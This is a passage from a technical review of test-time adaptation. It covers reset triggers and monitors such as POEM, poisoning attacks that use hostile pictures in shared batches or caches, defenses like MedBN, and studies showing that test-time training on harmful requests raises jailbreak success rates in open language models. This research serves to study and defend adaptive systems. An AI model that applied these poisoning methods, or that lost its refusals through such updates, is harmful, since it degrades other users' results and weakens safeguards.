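C is the entropy formula without its minus sign, applied to the batch's averaged prediction. With 1,000 classes, C is about −6.9 if that prediction is spread evenly and 0 if it falls entirely on one class. Unlike Tent's loss, C is much higher for a batch of confident, identical answers than for a batch of confident, varied ones. In a test with ETA on the hard level, the correlation between C and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

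The method resets the model when C exceeds its running average from earlier batches. After each reset, the average restarts at a high value and then falls, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset. When most of the pictures actually come from a few classes, the average rises along with C, so the imbalance does not cause repeated resets.

How much the method restores depends on how far C exceeds its running average, C̄:

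r = r₀ + λ(C − C̄)

Here r is the share of layers to restore, counting back from the output; r₀ is the minimum share; and λ controls how quickly the share grows. If a network has 15 layers and r is 0.5, the last eight return to their source values and the first seven keep their adapted values. Lim and colleagues start from the output because earlier studies of training on wrong labels found that the damage begins there.

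A further term in the loss recovers some of what the reset erased. Like EATA's anchor, it penalizes the squared distance of each important weight from a reference value, but the reference is an average of the model's earlier adapted weights instead of the source model's weights. The penalty grows stronger as the adapted model and the source model classify more pictures differently.

The quality of an anchor of this kind depends on the weights averaged into it. Lim and colleagues showed the risk by delaying the resets, so that more of the damaged weights entered the average. On four recurring corruptions, mean accuracy with ETA fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% that ETA reached without resets. Some of that loss may have come from using the damaged model for longer.

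The table gives their results on CCC with a ResNet-50. They reran every method, and some of their figures differ from those of Press and colleagues.

| Method | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA, no resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with adaptive and selective reset | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
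| ROID, no resets | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive and selective reset | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The method beats RDumb by about two percentage points on the easy and medium levels and by about seven on the hard level. Lim and colleagues describe the best hard-level result as a 44% improvement, which is the relative increase from 15.4% to 22.2%. They chose the method's settings on a held-out part of the hard level, which may give it an advantage on that level.

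Both the timing and the scope of the resets contribute to accuracy. In a smaller test with ROID on the hard level, the full method reached 21.4% accuracy. Replacing the trigger with a fixed interval reduced accuracy to 17.2%, and restoring every layer each time reduced it to 16.0%. Removing the recovery term lowered it by only about one point. About 38% of the resets still lowered accuracy, but by an average of 2.5 points instead of 11.55, and the model recovered in 32 batches.

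The trigger can be useful even when it wrongly signals collapse. When Lim and colleagues made it more sensitive, both false alarms and accuracy increased, perhaps because a batch with lopsided predictions is bad to train on even if the model has not collapsed.

Other methods sometimes do better than ROID with adaptive and selective reset. On the medium level with a vision transformer, REM scored 58.0% and the resetting method scored 53.6%. On the hard level, however, REM fell to 11.0%, below the source model's 14.8%, while the resetting method reached 28.1%. The resetting method's extra calculations also make it slower than RDumb, at 0.200 seconds per batch compared with 0.125.

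### Resetting when predictions change suddenly

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, keeps RDumb's way of adapting but replaces the schedule with a statistical trigger. One version watches the entropy H of the predictions and computes

z = |H − μ| / σ

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of recent entropy values. It resets the model if z exceeds a threshold, which worked best at 2.5. Another version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the current predicted probabilities differ from a reference based on earlier predictions. This can reveal a change in which classes the model favors even if its overall confidence stays the same.

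Mishra tried each trigger with a full reset and with a soft reset, which moves every adapted weight partway back to its source value. The tests used nine streams of a million images each, from the medium level of CCC.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source model | 16.8% |
| RDumb | 41.6% |
| Entropy trigger, full reset | 44.2% |
| Entropy trigger, soft reset | 41.7% |
| Divergence trigger, full reset | 43.8% |
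| Divergence trigger, soft reset | 41.7% |

Full resets gained two to three percentage points over RDumb, and soft resets gained almost nothing. Most of the benefit came where the corruptions changed fastest. The entropy trigger with full resets scored 43.1% there, compared with 37.4% for RDumb. Where the corruptions changed slowest, the scores were 45.2% and 44.7%. Mishra used streams shorter than a full CCC run and did not test the easy or hard levels, so the results do not show which of the two 2026 methods is better.

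Adaptive and selective reset also responds to a symptom of damage to the model, while RDumb++ responds to sudden change, which may come entirely from the images. A switch from fog to frost can trigger a reset in an undamaged model. A slow decline could fail to trigger one, because μ would follow the entropy down and z might never become large. Mishra cautions that both signals may be unreliable if the classes are very unbalanced, the pseudo-labels are poor or someone manipulates the inputs.

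### Betting on a change in confidence

The thresholds in these methods are set by trial and error, so an operator cannot say in advance how often they will give false alarms. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) built a detector whose false alarm rate can be stated in advance. Their method, POEM, also tries to make the entropies of new predictions follow the same distribution as the source model's entropies on familiar pictures, rather than making them low as Tent does.

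Before deployment, POEM runs the source model on unlabeled pictures held out from the original data and records the entropy of each prediction. After deployment, it ranks the entropy of each new prediction against the recorded entropies on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank of 0.9 means the new entropy is higher than 90% of those. If the new pictures come from the same distribution as the original data, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5.

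POEM then places an imaginary bet that the ranks are not behaving this way. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each picture:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + ε(u − 0.5))

The stake ε lies between −2 and 2, and POEM must choose it before seeing u. A positive stake is a bet that the entropy will be high. If ε is 1 and u is 0.9, wealth grows by a factor of 1.4, and 14 such pictures in a row would raise it from 1 to about 111. If u is 0.1, wealth shrinks by a factor of 0.6. When nothing has changed, no strategy for choosing ε can increase wealth on average, so a large increase is evidence of a shift.

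The same stake guides the adaptation. POEM converts each rank into an adjusted rank,

Q(u) = (ε/2)u² + (1 − ε/2)u

and trains the model toward the entropy that has this rank among the recorded values. With ε at 1, a rank of 0.9 becomes 0.855, so the model learns to be slightly more confident. If the model has become too confident, ε turns negative and the adjustment raises the entropy, which Tent's loss would never do. If ε is zero, Q(u) equals u and the weights stay where they are.

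The guarantee limits false alarms. As long as the entropies still follow the source distribution, the probability that wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how long the stream runs or how often the operator checks. Bar and colleagues also prove that POEM's stakes do nearly as well as the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight, which limits how much detection power the method loses by learning the stakes as it goes.

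Neither result is about accuracy. Bar and colleagues say that POEM has a "no-harm" effect when the data have not changed, but their evidence is experimental. On clean ImageNet images, POEM barely changed the weights, while the other methods changed them more and tended to make the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. On the most severe corruptions, a vision transformer scored 67.4% with POEM, 64.1% with EATA and 51.7% with no adaptation. With a ResNet-50, POEM's lead over EATA was only 0.3 percentage points. On long streams, the longest of which had 112,500 images, POEM performed about as well as the strongest alternatives.

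An alarm is also weak evidence about whether the model is right. A change in the mix of classes can set it off even if the pictures are otherwise normal, as Bar and colleagues acknowledge. The absence of an alarm is no more conclusive, because a model can give wrong answers with the same spread of confidence it once had when giving right ones. POEM adds to this concern because it trains the model to reproduce the source entropies. If that training succeeded, the alarm would stop whether or not the answers had improved. Bar and colleagues suggest using the detector to decide when to reset a model, but they did not test this.

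### What every reset depends on

A reset returns a model to a saved state, so it helps only if that state is good enough for the current inputs. On the hard level of CCC, for example, the saved ResNet-50 classifies about one picture in 75 correctly. Restoring the source weights would also not have fixed the classifier that labeled every tissue image from a new hospital as normal, because the source model already missed most of the tumors.

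A triggered reset works only if its trigger detects the failure that matters. If a classifier began to label cats as dogs and dogs as cats, in equal numbers and with its usual confidence, a trigger based on the average entropy or the concentration of its predictions would miss the error. The problem would be worse for alignment. A language model that stopped refusing harmful requests might be no more confident than before and no less varied in its answers, so an operator would have to test directly whether it still refuses them.

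Even a well-timed reset does not correct earlier outputs, such as a diagnosis that a hospital has already used. RDumb can process 64,000 images between resets, and a triggered reset requires some evidence of failure first. To find the affected cases, the operator would need to have saved the inputs and then rerun them on a trusted model.

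## Hostile inputs in shared statistics and caches

Tent and similar methods can fail by accident, but someone can also make them fail deliberately by poisoning them, which means supplying inputs chosen to make a learning system learn something harmful. A misleading picture given to a frozen classifier can spoil only the answer to that picture, but if several people share a classifier that adapts, the picture can also change the answers other people get. All the experiments in this section measured the accuracy of image classifiers, not alignment.

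### How one picture affects another

Many adaptation methods, including Tent, recalculate batch-normalization statistics from whichever pictures arrive together. Suppose eight people each submit one picture, and at some point in the network seven of the pictures produce a signal of 1 and the eighth produces 9. The mean is (7 × 1 + 9)/8 = 2. Normalization subtracts the mean, so the seven pictures now have a value of −1 at that point, instead of the 0 they would have had if the eighth had also produced 1. The eighth picture therefore changes the values that every later layer receives for the other seven, even though those pictures are unaltered.

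If the eighth picture produced 81, the mean would be 11. The median of the eight values stays at 1 however extreme the eighth value becomes.

A hostile picture can also act through the weights. Tent's gradient step lowers the average entropy of the whole batch, so every picture has some influence on the shared scales and shifts, and those changes carry over to later batches. Resetting the weights after each batch would stop the carry-over but would not protect the other pictures in the hostile one's batch. Group and layer normalization protect those pictures from distorted statistics but not from a bad weight update.

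### The first demonstrations

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked six methods: one that only recalculates the statistics, four that train on pseudo-labels, and Tent. In each trial they picked one ordinary picture and a wrong label for it, then placed hostile pictures in the same batch of 200. The attack succeeded if the model gave the untouched picture the chosen label.

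On ImageNet-C, attacks using five hostile pictures (2.5% of the batch) succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials, depending on the method. Attacks using ten succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, and those using 20 succeeded every time. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack. Attacks using ten succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, and it took 40 to reach 83% to 93%.

Wu and colleagues also tried to increase errors across the whole batch. With 20 hostile pictures among 200, Tent's error rate on the other ImageNet-C pictures rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. Another version of the attack, tested on CIFAR-10-C, targeted a single picture. It succeeded in more than 75% of trials and lowered accuracy on the other pictures by only about two percentage points, which an operator could easily overlook.

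Most of these attacks worked through the batch statistics alone, so the attacker did not need to know which adaptation method the service used. However, the attacker had to have the model's current weights and see every other picture in the batch. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of someone with this access.

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, gave the attacker much less. Their attacker knew the adaptation method but saw neither the target model's weights nor its answers, and prepared hostile pictures with the help of a substitute model trained on different data. They tested four methods:

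- Tent.
- RPL, which resembles Tent but trains on pseudo-labels with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong ones.
- DUA, which keeps a running average of the normalization statistics and updates it after each picture.
- TTT, which rotates each picture and trains much of the network to recognize the rotation.

In the best-known result, ten hostile images lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 using DUA from 76.2% to 41.8% on clean CIFAR-100 images. DUA's update rule helps explain why so few were enough. It gives the first image a weight of about 10% in the running average and each later one less, down to a minimum of 0.5%. With the settings in this experiment, the first ten images make up about 55% of the average, and the statistics from training make up the other 45%.

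Tent was much harder to damage. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on foggy pictures and 15.2 on low-contrast ones after 40 batches of only hostile pictures (8,000 in total). In a mixed stream where each batch had a 20% chance of being hostile, accuracy with Tent fell by between 2.9 and 11.6 points, depending on the type of picture.

The TTT models used group normalization, so they had no batch statistics to distort. Even so, 50 hostile pictures cut one model's accuracy on blurred pictures to 30.9%, about half the unadapted model's accuracy. Bad weight updates can therefore do serious harm even without distorted batch statistics.

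### How far clean pictures repair the damage

Cong and colleagues then fed clean pictures to the poisoned models. With DUA, 500 clean pictures restored accuracy on blurred pictures to its normal level of about 66%, whether the model had first received 50 or 500 hostile ones. After 20 hostile pictures, 100 clean ones brought accuracy back to only 64.5%.

A DUA model scored 66.2% when it received 500 hostile pictures and then 500 clean ones, but 44.4% when the clean ones came first. The order matters because the model uses a running average. Once each new picture has a weight of 0.5%, 500 updates reduce the weight of everything before them to 0.995^500, or about 8%, whether the earlier pictures were hostile or clean.

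Clean data received before an attack gives little protection. With test-time training (TTT), 5,000 clean pictures raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 hostile pictures then lowered it by 22.6. Cong and colleagues say that models inevitably recover from their attacks, but this assumes the attacker stops.

They tried to clean the incoming pictures by compressing them, reducing their color depth and randomly resizing them, but none of these methods protected the model. Training the source model on hostile pictures beforehand prevented the drop in accuracy, but it made the model less accurate to begin with and took about 13 times as long per pass through the training data.

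### What a realistic attacker could do

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both experiments overstated the danger. They object to Wu and colleagues' experiment because an outsider can't read an adapting model's weights, which change constantly on the operator's servers, and because a normal service doesn't show one user's pictures to another. They also object that Cong and colleagues poisoned the model before ordinary adaptation began. This last objection applies better to Cong and colleagues' ten-picture result than to their tests with mixed streams.

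Su and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's design and its original weights, which are public for many models. The attacker could see only their own pictures and the model's answers to them, and had to send the pictures while other people were using the service. Every picture counted toward the attacker's budget, since repeated queries from one account might raise an alarm.

They adapted the two earlier attacks to these rules and added two new ones. One new attack used pictures that leave the model very unsure, which produces large updates in methods like Tent. The other used pictures that the model confidently gets wrong, which can pass a filter that removes uncertain predictions. The table gives error rates on other users' pictures. "Earlier attacks" means the more damaging of the two adapted attacks, and "worst attack" means the most damaging of all those tested.

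| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, earlier attacks | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | – | – | 82.1% | – |
| Tent | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% | – | – |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
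| ROID | 16.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

Under these rules the earlier attacks did little harm to any method except Tent and, to a lesser extent, EATA. Su and colleagues' conclusion that adaptation is more robust than people had believed holds for CoTTA and ROID, whose error rates on CIFAR-10-C rose by less than three points under the worst attack. But a realistic attacker could make Tent far less accurate than the unadapted model, so the conclusion doesn't extend to that method.

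On ImageNet-C, every method was still more accurate under attack than the unadapted model, so an operator who cared only about average accuracy might reasonably accept the risk of adapting. But an attacker with a narrower aim can do more. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), the attacker also could not see other users' pictures, yet made pictures carrying a chosen visual mark receive a chosen wrong label about 90% of the time while the overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal.

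### Replacing the mean with the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, proposed a defense based on the difference between the mean and the median. In place of the batch mean μ and standard deviation σ, MedBN uses η and ρ:

η = median(z)

ρ² = mean((z − η)²)

where z stands for the values of one internal signal across the batch. Park and colleagues prove that a single hostile value can move a mean by any amount. Hostile values cannot move a median beyond the range of the ordinary values unless they make up at least half of the total.

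The spread, ρ, is less protected because it is still based on a mean. For the eight values above, ρ² is (7 × 0 + 64)/8 = 8, slightly more than the ordinary variance of 7. The extreme value no longer shifts the other pictures, but it can still shrink the differences between them. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which gave a strong defense but lowered accuracy substantially, so they kept the mean.

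The MedBN tests favored the attacker, who knew the model, the defense and every picture in the batch. The results below are for the method that only recalculates the statistics, with 40 hostile pictures per batch of 200 on CIFAR-10-C and 20 on ImageNet-C. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Ordinary batch norm | MedBN |
|---|---|---|
| Success against one chosen picture, CIFAR-10-C | 83.9% | 19.2% |
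| Success against one chosen picture, ImageNet-C | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| Error rate when attacked, CIFAR-10-C | 31.0% | 22.3% |
| Error rate when attacked, ImageNet-C | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| Error rate with no attack, CIFAR-10-C | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| Error rate with no attack, ImageNet-C | 66.6% | 69.6% |

MedBN stopped almost all targeted attacks on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, about one in five still succeeded, rising to 38% when the batch contained 80 hostile images. Without an attack, MedBN reduces accuracy only slightly, though the drop of three percentage points on ImageNet-C is noticeable.

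MedBN is less effective when damage builds up in the weights. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent with MedBN had an error rate of 20.3% when the attacker poisoned one batch and 25.8% when the attacker poisoned every batch. With ordinary batch normalization, the rates were 28.1% and 35.7%.

The most useful defenses for the weights are ones researchers built to prevent accidental drift. Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C and added protections one at a time. The first figure in each row is for the attack that leaves the model unsure, and the second is for the one that makes it confidently wrong.

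| Protection | Error, "unsure" attack | Error, "confidently wrong" attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip uncertain pictures | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also train for consistent answers on altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also use a slowly averaged teacher | 19.8% | 20.2% |

With all three protections, the error rate was close to Tent's 19.7% without an attack. Randomly restoring some weights, as CoTTA does, helped on its own but added nothing to these three.

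Skipping uncertain pictures worked much less well against the confident attack. Park and colleagues found that this was because hostile pictures in their experiments tended to have low entropy, meaning that the model was confident about them. When these made up 20% of a batch, they still made up at least 15% of the pictures that passed two such filters. Filtering by confidence works only if harmful inputs look uncertain, and an attacker can choose ones that don't.

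Methods that adapt to each image separately and keep nothing afterward avoid this problem, but Wu and colleagues note that they usually perform worse than methods that use a batch.

### Caches that leave the weights alone

Some newer methods store past examples instead of changing the network. The best known is the training-free dynamic adapter (TDA), which Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. TDA works with CLIP, a vision-language model that converts the picture and the class descriptions into lists of numbers, called features, and picks the class whose features best match the picture's.

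TDA keeps a small cache of pictures for each class, stored as features. It handles each new picture as follows:

1. CLIP predicts a class, and TDA calculates the entropy of the prediction.
2. If the cache holds fewer than three pictures for that class, TDA adds the new one, with CLIP's prediction as its pseudo-label.
3. If the cache is full for that class, TDA finds the stored picture with the highest entropy and replaces it if the new one has lower entropy.
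4. TDA raises the score of each class according to how closely the new picture resembles the ones stored under it.

The adjusted score of class c is

score(c) = s(c) + Σ α·exp(−β(1 − z_i))

where s(c) is CLIP's own score and the sum runs over the pictures stored under c. The similarity z_i between the new picture and stored picture i is 1 if their features point in the same direction, and lower otherwise. α sets how much the cache counts, and β sets how quickly a stored picture's influence fades as similarity drops. A second cache holds up to two moderately uncertain pictures per class, which TDA uses as evidence of what a similar picture is not.

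Suppose CLIP confidently labels a picture of a dog in the snow "wolf", and the picture enters the cache as the first one under "wolf". The next picture shows another dog in the snow, and CLIP labels it correctly, with a score of 2.00 for "dog" and 1.70 for "wolf". The cache already holds three pictures under "dog", all taken indoors and all with lower entropy, so TDA does not store the new one. If α is 1, β is 5 and we ignore the second cache, the new picture's similarity of 0.9 to the mislabeled one adds exp(−0.5), or 0.61, to the score for "wolf". Its similarity to each of the three indoor dogs is 0.5, which adds 3 × exp(−2.5), or 0.25, to the score for "dog". The totals are 2.31 for "wolf" and 2.25 for "dog", so the cache changes the correct answer to a wrong one.

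The replacement rule makes a confident mistake hard to remove. The mislabeled dog stays in the cache until CLIP has labeled three other pictures "wolf" with lower entropy. However, the mistake does not cause further mistakes in the cache, because TDA takes its pseudo-labels from CLIP's own predictions and not from the adjusted scores. If TDA had stored the second dog, it would have used the label "dog", even though its final answer was "wolf". In Tent, a mistake can affect later updates, because each update changes the model that produces the next predictions.

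Karmanov and colleagues tested TDA on ImageNet, four ImageNet variants and ten other image datasets, using two versions of CLIP. TDA raised accuracy in all 30 comparisons. With the larger version, average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants rose from 59.4% to 63.9%. With the smaller version, TDA took 16 minutes to classify 50,000 ImageNet images, compared with 12 minutes for CLIP alone and almost 13 hours for a method that trains a new text prompt for each image.

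### Wrong labels in the cache

Mistakes in these caches are common. In *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the share of wrong labels among TDA's confident examples. The share started high and fell as better examples replaced worse ones, but never below 20%. They also found that a similar cache filled with correctly labeled pictures was much more accurate, which they attribute to the wrong labels in TDA's cache.

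We should expect early mistakes, because step 2 has no confidence requirement. TDA stores whatever CLIP assigns to a class as long as the class has an empty place. Once the class is full, the only test is entropy. *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) also criticizes most cache methods for relying on entropy alone.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy stores up to 12 pictures per class and describes each class by the average and spread of their features, so that one wrong entry counts for less. They report 65.3% accuracy on ImageNet with the smaller version of CLIP, compared with 61.4% for TDA. The comparison is approximate because they tested on a random sample of 2,000 pictures, while their figure for TDA matches Karmanov and colleagues' result on all 50,000. Unlike TDA, their method uses gradient steps to adjust the stored class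 averages.

Other researchers have changed what gets into the cache. *RADC* (2026) selects images by how clearly their features separate the classes and how uncertain those features are, and it keeps a second cache for the part of the image that shows the object. *Towards Purified Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers images that contain several objects. It relies on regions whose predictions agree with the prediction for the whole image, and it keeps refreshing the cache with newer reliable examples.

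All this work concerns unintentional errors. No one appears to have published a direct test of deliberately planting entries in a cache like TDA's. The nearest experiment is in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (2026), which measured accuracy when an attacker had altered the pictures being classified to fool CLIP. Using a cache alone raised accuracy on a group of specialized datasets from 4.7% to 27.1%. This shows that a cache can help against altered pictures, but not how well it works when an attacker targets the cache itself.

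### Comparing caches with weight updates

TDA's formula limits how much a planted entry could change a score. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so each stored picture adds at most α to the score of one class, and three pictures add at most 3α. If CLIP's score for the right class leads by more than that, no set of entries in the cache of confident examples can change the answer. Close cases, where CLIP most needs help, remain exposed. Tent has no comparable limit, because its changes accumulate over thousands of steps.

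With five places per class, TDA's cache also holds at most 5,000 entries for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, however many pictures it processes. An operator could check that many by hand if the service kept the original pictures, since the cache holds only features, which a person can't read. Weights are even harder to inspect, because each scale or shift reflects every batch the model has adapted to and can't be separated into the effects of individual pictures.

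Deleting a bad entry from TDA's cache removes its influence on all later answers, except that any good picture it pushed out or kept from entering stays missing. Emptying the cache restores CLIP's original behavior exactly. To remove the effect of one bad batch from Tent's weights, an operator would have to restore a version saved before that batch and repeat every later update without it.

These advantages depend on keeping the examples separate. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* replaces the cache with one running summary of past pictures per class, called a prototype. This method averaged 69.4% accuracy on ten datasets, versus 68.0% for TDA and 65.6% for CLIP alone, and ran faster than TDA. But once the system merges a picture into a prototype, the operator can no longer find and delete it separately.

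## Language models that train on the prompt before answering

With test-time training, a language model takes a few gradient steps on the prompt or on related examples, answers with the altered weights, and then usually restores the original ones. The loss is usually next-word prediction, which *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes as a natural training signal because every prompt supplies it. But this loss measures only how well the model predicts the words of a request, not how well it judges whether to fulfill it.

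### Learning from worked examples

One reason to train on a prompt is to solve unfamiliar problems. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Their system handles each puzzle as follows:

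1. It sets one pair aside as a practice question and keeps the others as examples, then repeats this for every pair.
2. It creates more practice questions by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping colors and reordering the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. It trains a LoRA add-on, or adapter, on these questions.
4. It solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle and takes a vote among the answers.

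The method trains a new adapter for each puzzle. On the 400 puzzles of the public validation set, with two attempts at each, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 18.3% to 47.1%. With a stronger base model it reached 53.0%, compared with 60.2% for the average person. Some of the gain may come from the voting in step 4 rather than the training.

The gains were smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks such as matching brackets and putting adjectives in the right order. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.5% when it only read ten worked examples of a task and 57.8% when it also trained on them. Accuracy rose by at least two percentage points on twelve tasks and fell by at least that much on two, including evaluating true-or-false expressions, where it dropped from 85.7% to 80.4%.

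Akyürek and colleagues also tried one adapter for all the tasks. It did worse than separate adapters on ARC but better on BIG-Bench Hard, so separate adapters are not always more accurate.

### Finding a detail in a long document

Language models often miss a relevant line in a long text. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, trace this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. The model scores each earlier word for relevance and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If m other words score within Δ of the relevant one, the relevant word's weight is at most

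1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ))

If Δ is 5, the relevant word can receive up to 60% of the attention when 100 other words compete with it, but at most 1.5% when 10,000 do. Longer written reasoning does little to help, because the model produces each new word with the same attention mechanism, and a line that gets almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the reasoning.

Bansal and colleagues' method changes the scores instead. The model reads the document once and stores the results, then takes a few gradient steps on short passages picked at random. These steps update only the query matrices, which help determine which earlier words the model draws on as it processes each word. On parts of two sets of long-document tests, this raised Qwen3-4B's average benchmark score by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points, and it did better than longer reasoning with the same amount of computation. Updating all the weights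 would take far more computation. For a document of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single step would take as much as generating about 120,000 tokens.

### Models built to update as they read

Developers train most language models to work with fixed weights, so the training doesn't prepare them for updates in use. Tandon and colleagues trained a model to update its weights as it processes text. During its original training, they ran these updates on each document and adjusted the starting weights so that the model would predict well after updating. In use, the model takes a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens. It can look back directly at only about 8,000 tokens, and whatever it retains from earlier text is in its weights.

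With 128,000 tokens of text, this model ran 2.7 times faster than a model that attends to all of the text, and it was slightly better at predicting the next word. It was much worse at exact recall, finding a random identifier buried in a text of that length 3% of the time, compared with 64% for the full-attention model. The model also trains on its own writing, taking another training step whenever its answer fills a batch of 1,000 tokens, so its weights can change partway through a long reply.

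*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo et al., 2026) adapts existing models by updating one matrix in some of their layers. The matrix returns to its original values at the start of each new document. On RULER, an artificial test of how well models use long texts, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, the score fell from 96.6% to 96.1%. The models with and without the method had received the same additional training on long texts.

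This advantage almost disappeared when Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about long chat histories. The model scored 33.4% without updates and 33.6% with them. The researchers suspected that irrelevant passages were diluting the useful ones, since each passage changed the weights with equal strength. Accuracy rose to 37.8% when they strengthened the updates from passages that contained the answer, but fell as low as 29.6% when they strengthened the updates from the other passages, so irrelevant text can still affect how the model answers a question.

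All these experiments measured accuracy or the quality of the model's predictions, not alignment.

### Refusals after training on the request

Antonelli and colleagues tested alignment directly in May 2026. They used seven open models, 50 harmful requests and ten answers to each request, restoring the original weights after every answer. In the mildest condition, the model took one to ten gradient steps on the request and then answered it. The training text contained no answer and no example of compliance, so the model trained only to predict the words of the request.

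Average ASR@10 rose from 4% to 17% with small adapter updates. The table gives each model's ASR@10 and the average for each number of steps, calculated from these figures.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
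| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 4.0% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure combines each model's worst result, whichever number of steps produced it. No single number of steps gave an average above 12.9%, and after ten steps the average was only 1.7 percentage points above the starting level. Taking the worst of four results also tends to exaggerate an effect, because some of the variation between results is chance. The worst case still matters because an operator can't tell in advance which number of steps will do the most damage to a given model.

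Llama3 70B's rise from 4% to 8% means it fulfilled two more requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. Qwen2.5 7B went from one request to 19, Llama3 8B from one to 11, and Qwen3 8B from none to eight. Changes of that size are much harder to explain by chance. Neither Qwen3 32B nor Gemma with an adapter ever rose above its starting level.

Updating all the weights gave similar results in the five smaller models. Gemma's ASR@10 reached 18% after one step, and Llama3 8B's reached 24% after two. The worst results averaged 20%, compared with 4% before the updates.

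The damaged models still refused most of the time. Qwen2.5 7B, the worst case, gave a harmful answer in 17.8% of individual tries. Across the seven models, the average share of harmful answers rose from 1.2% to 8.0%, again using each model's worst step.

Antonelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other sets of requests. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, average ASR@10 was 4.7% without updates, 19.6% after one step and 8.6% after ten. On 48 requests about especially dangerous subjects, it was 30% without updates, 46% after one step and 26% after ten. ASR@10 therefore rose after one step in all three sets, but the effect of longer training was less consistent.

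### What the updates may have changed

Antonelli and colleagues conclude that test-time training is enough to erode safety, even without harmful data. The training text was itself a harmful request, so it was harmless only in the sense that no attacker had added anything to it. The experiment does not show what happens when a model trains on an ordinary question.

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested a chat system that trains on each user message and keeps the changes until the chat ends, running 100 hostile conversations with each of four models. Average ASR@10 was 43.8% with fixed weights and 66.0% when the models trained on the hostile messages. When the models had the same conversations but trained on harmless text, the average was 43.5%, whether or not the text was on the same topic, though individual models moved by as much as 11 percentage points in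 either direction. This suggests that what a model trains on matters more than whether it updates, but the two studies used different settings and models.

The choice of settings also limits what the May study can show. Antonelli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and adapter size to make hostile training data effective, then used the same settings for the mildest condition, training on the request alone. They therefore did not choose settings to make that condition look as harmful as possible. But an operator would tune for accuracy and might choose gentler updates. Antonelli and colleagues did not tune settings separately for the two largest models, which may seem resistant partly because the settings didn't suit them.

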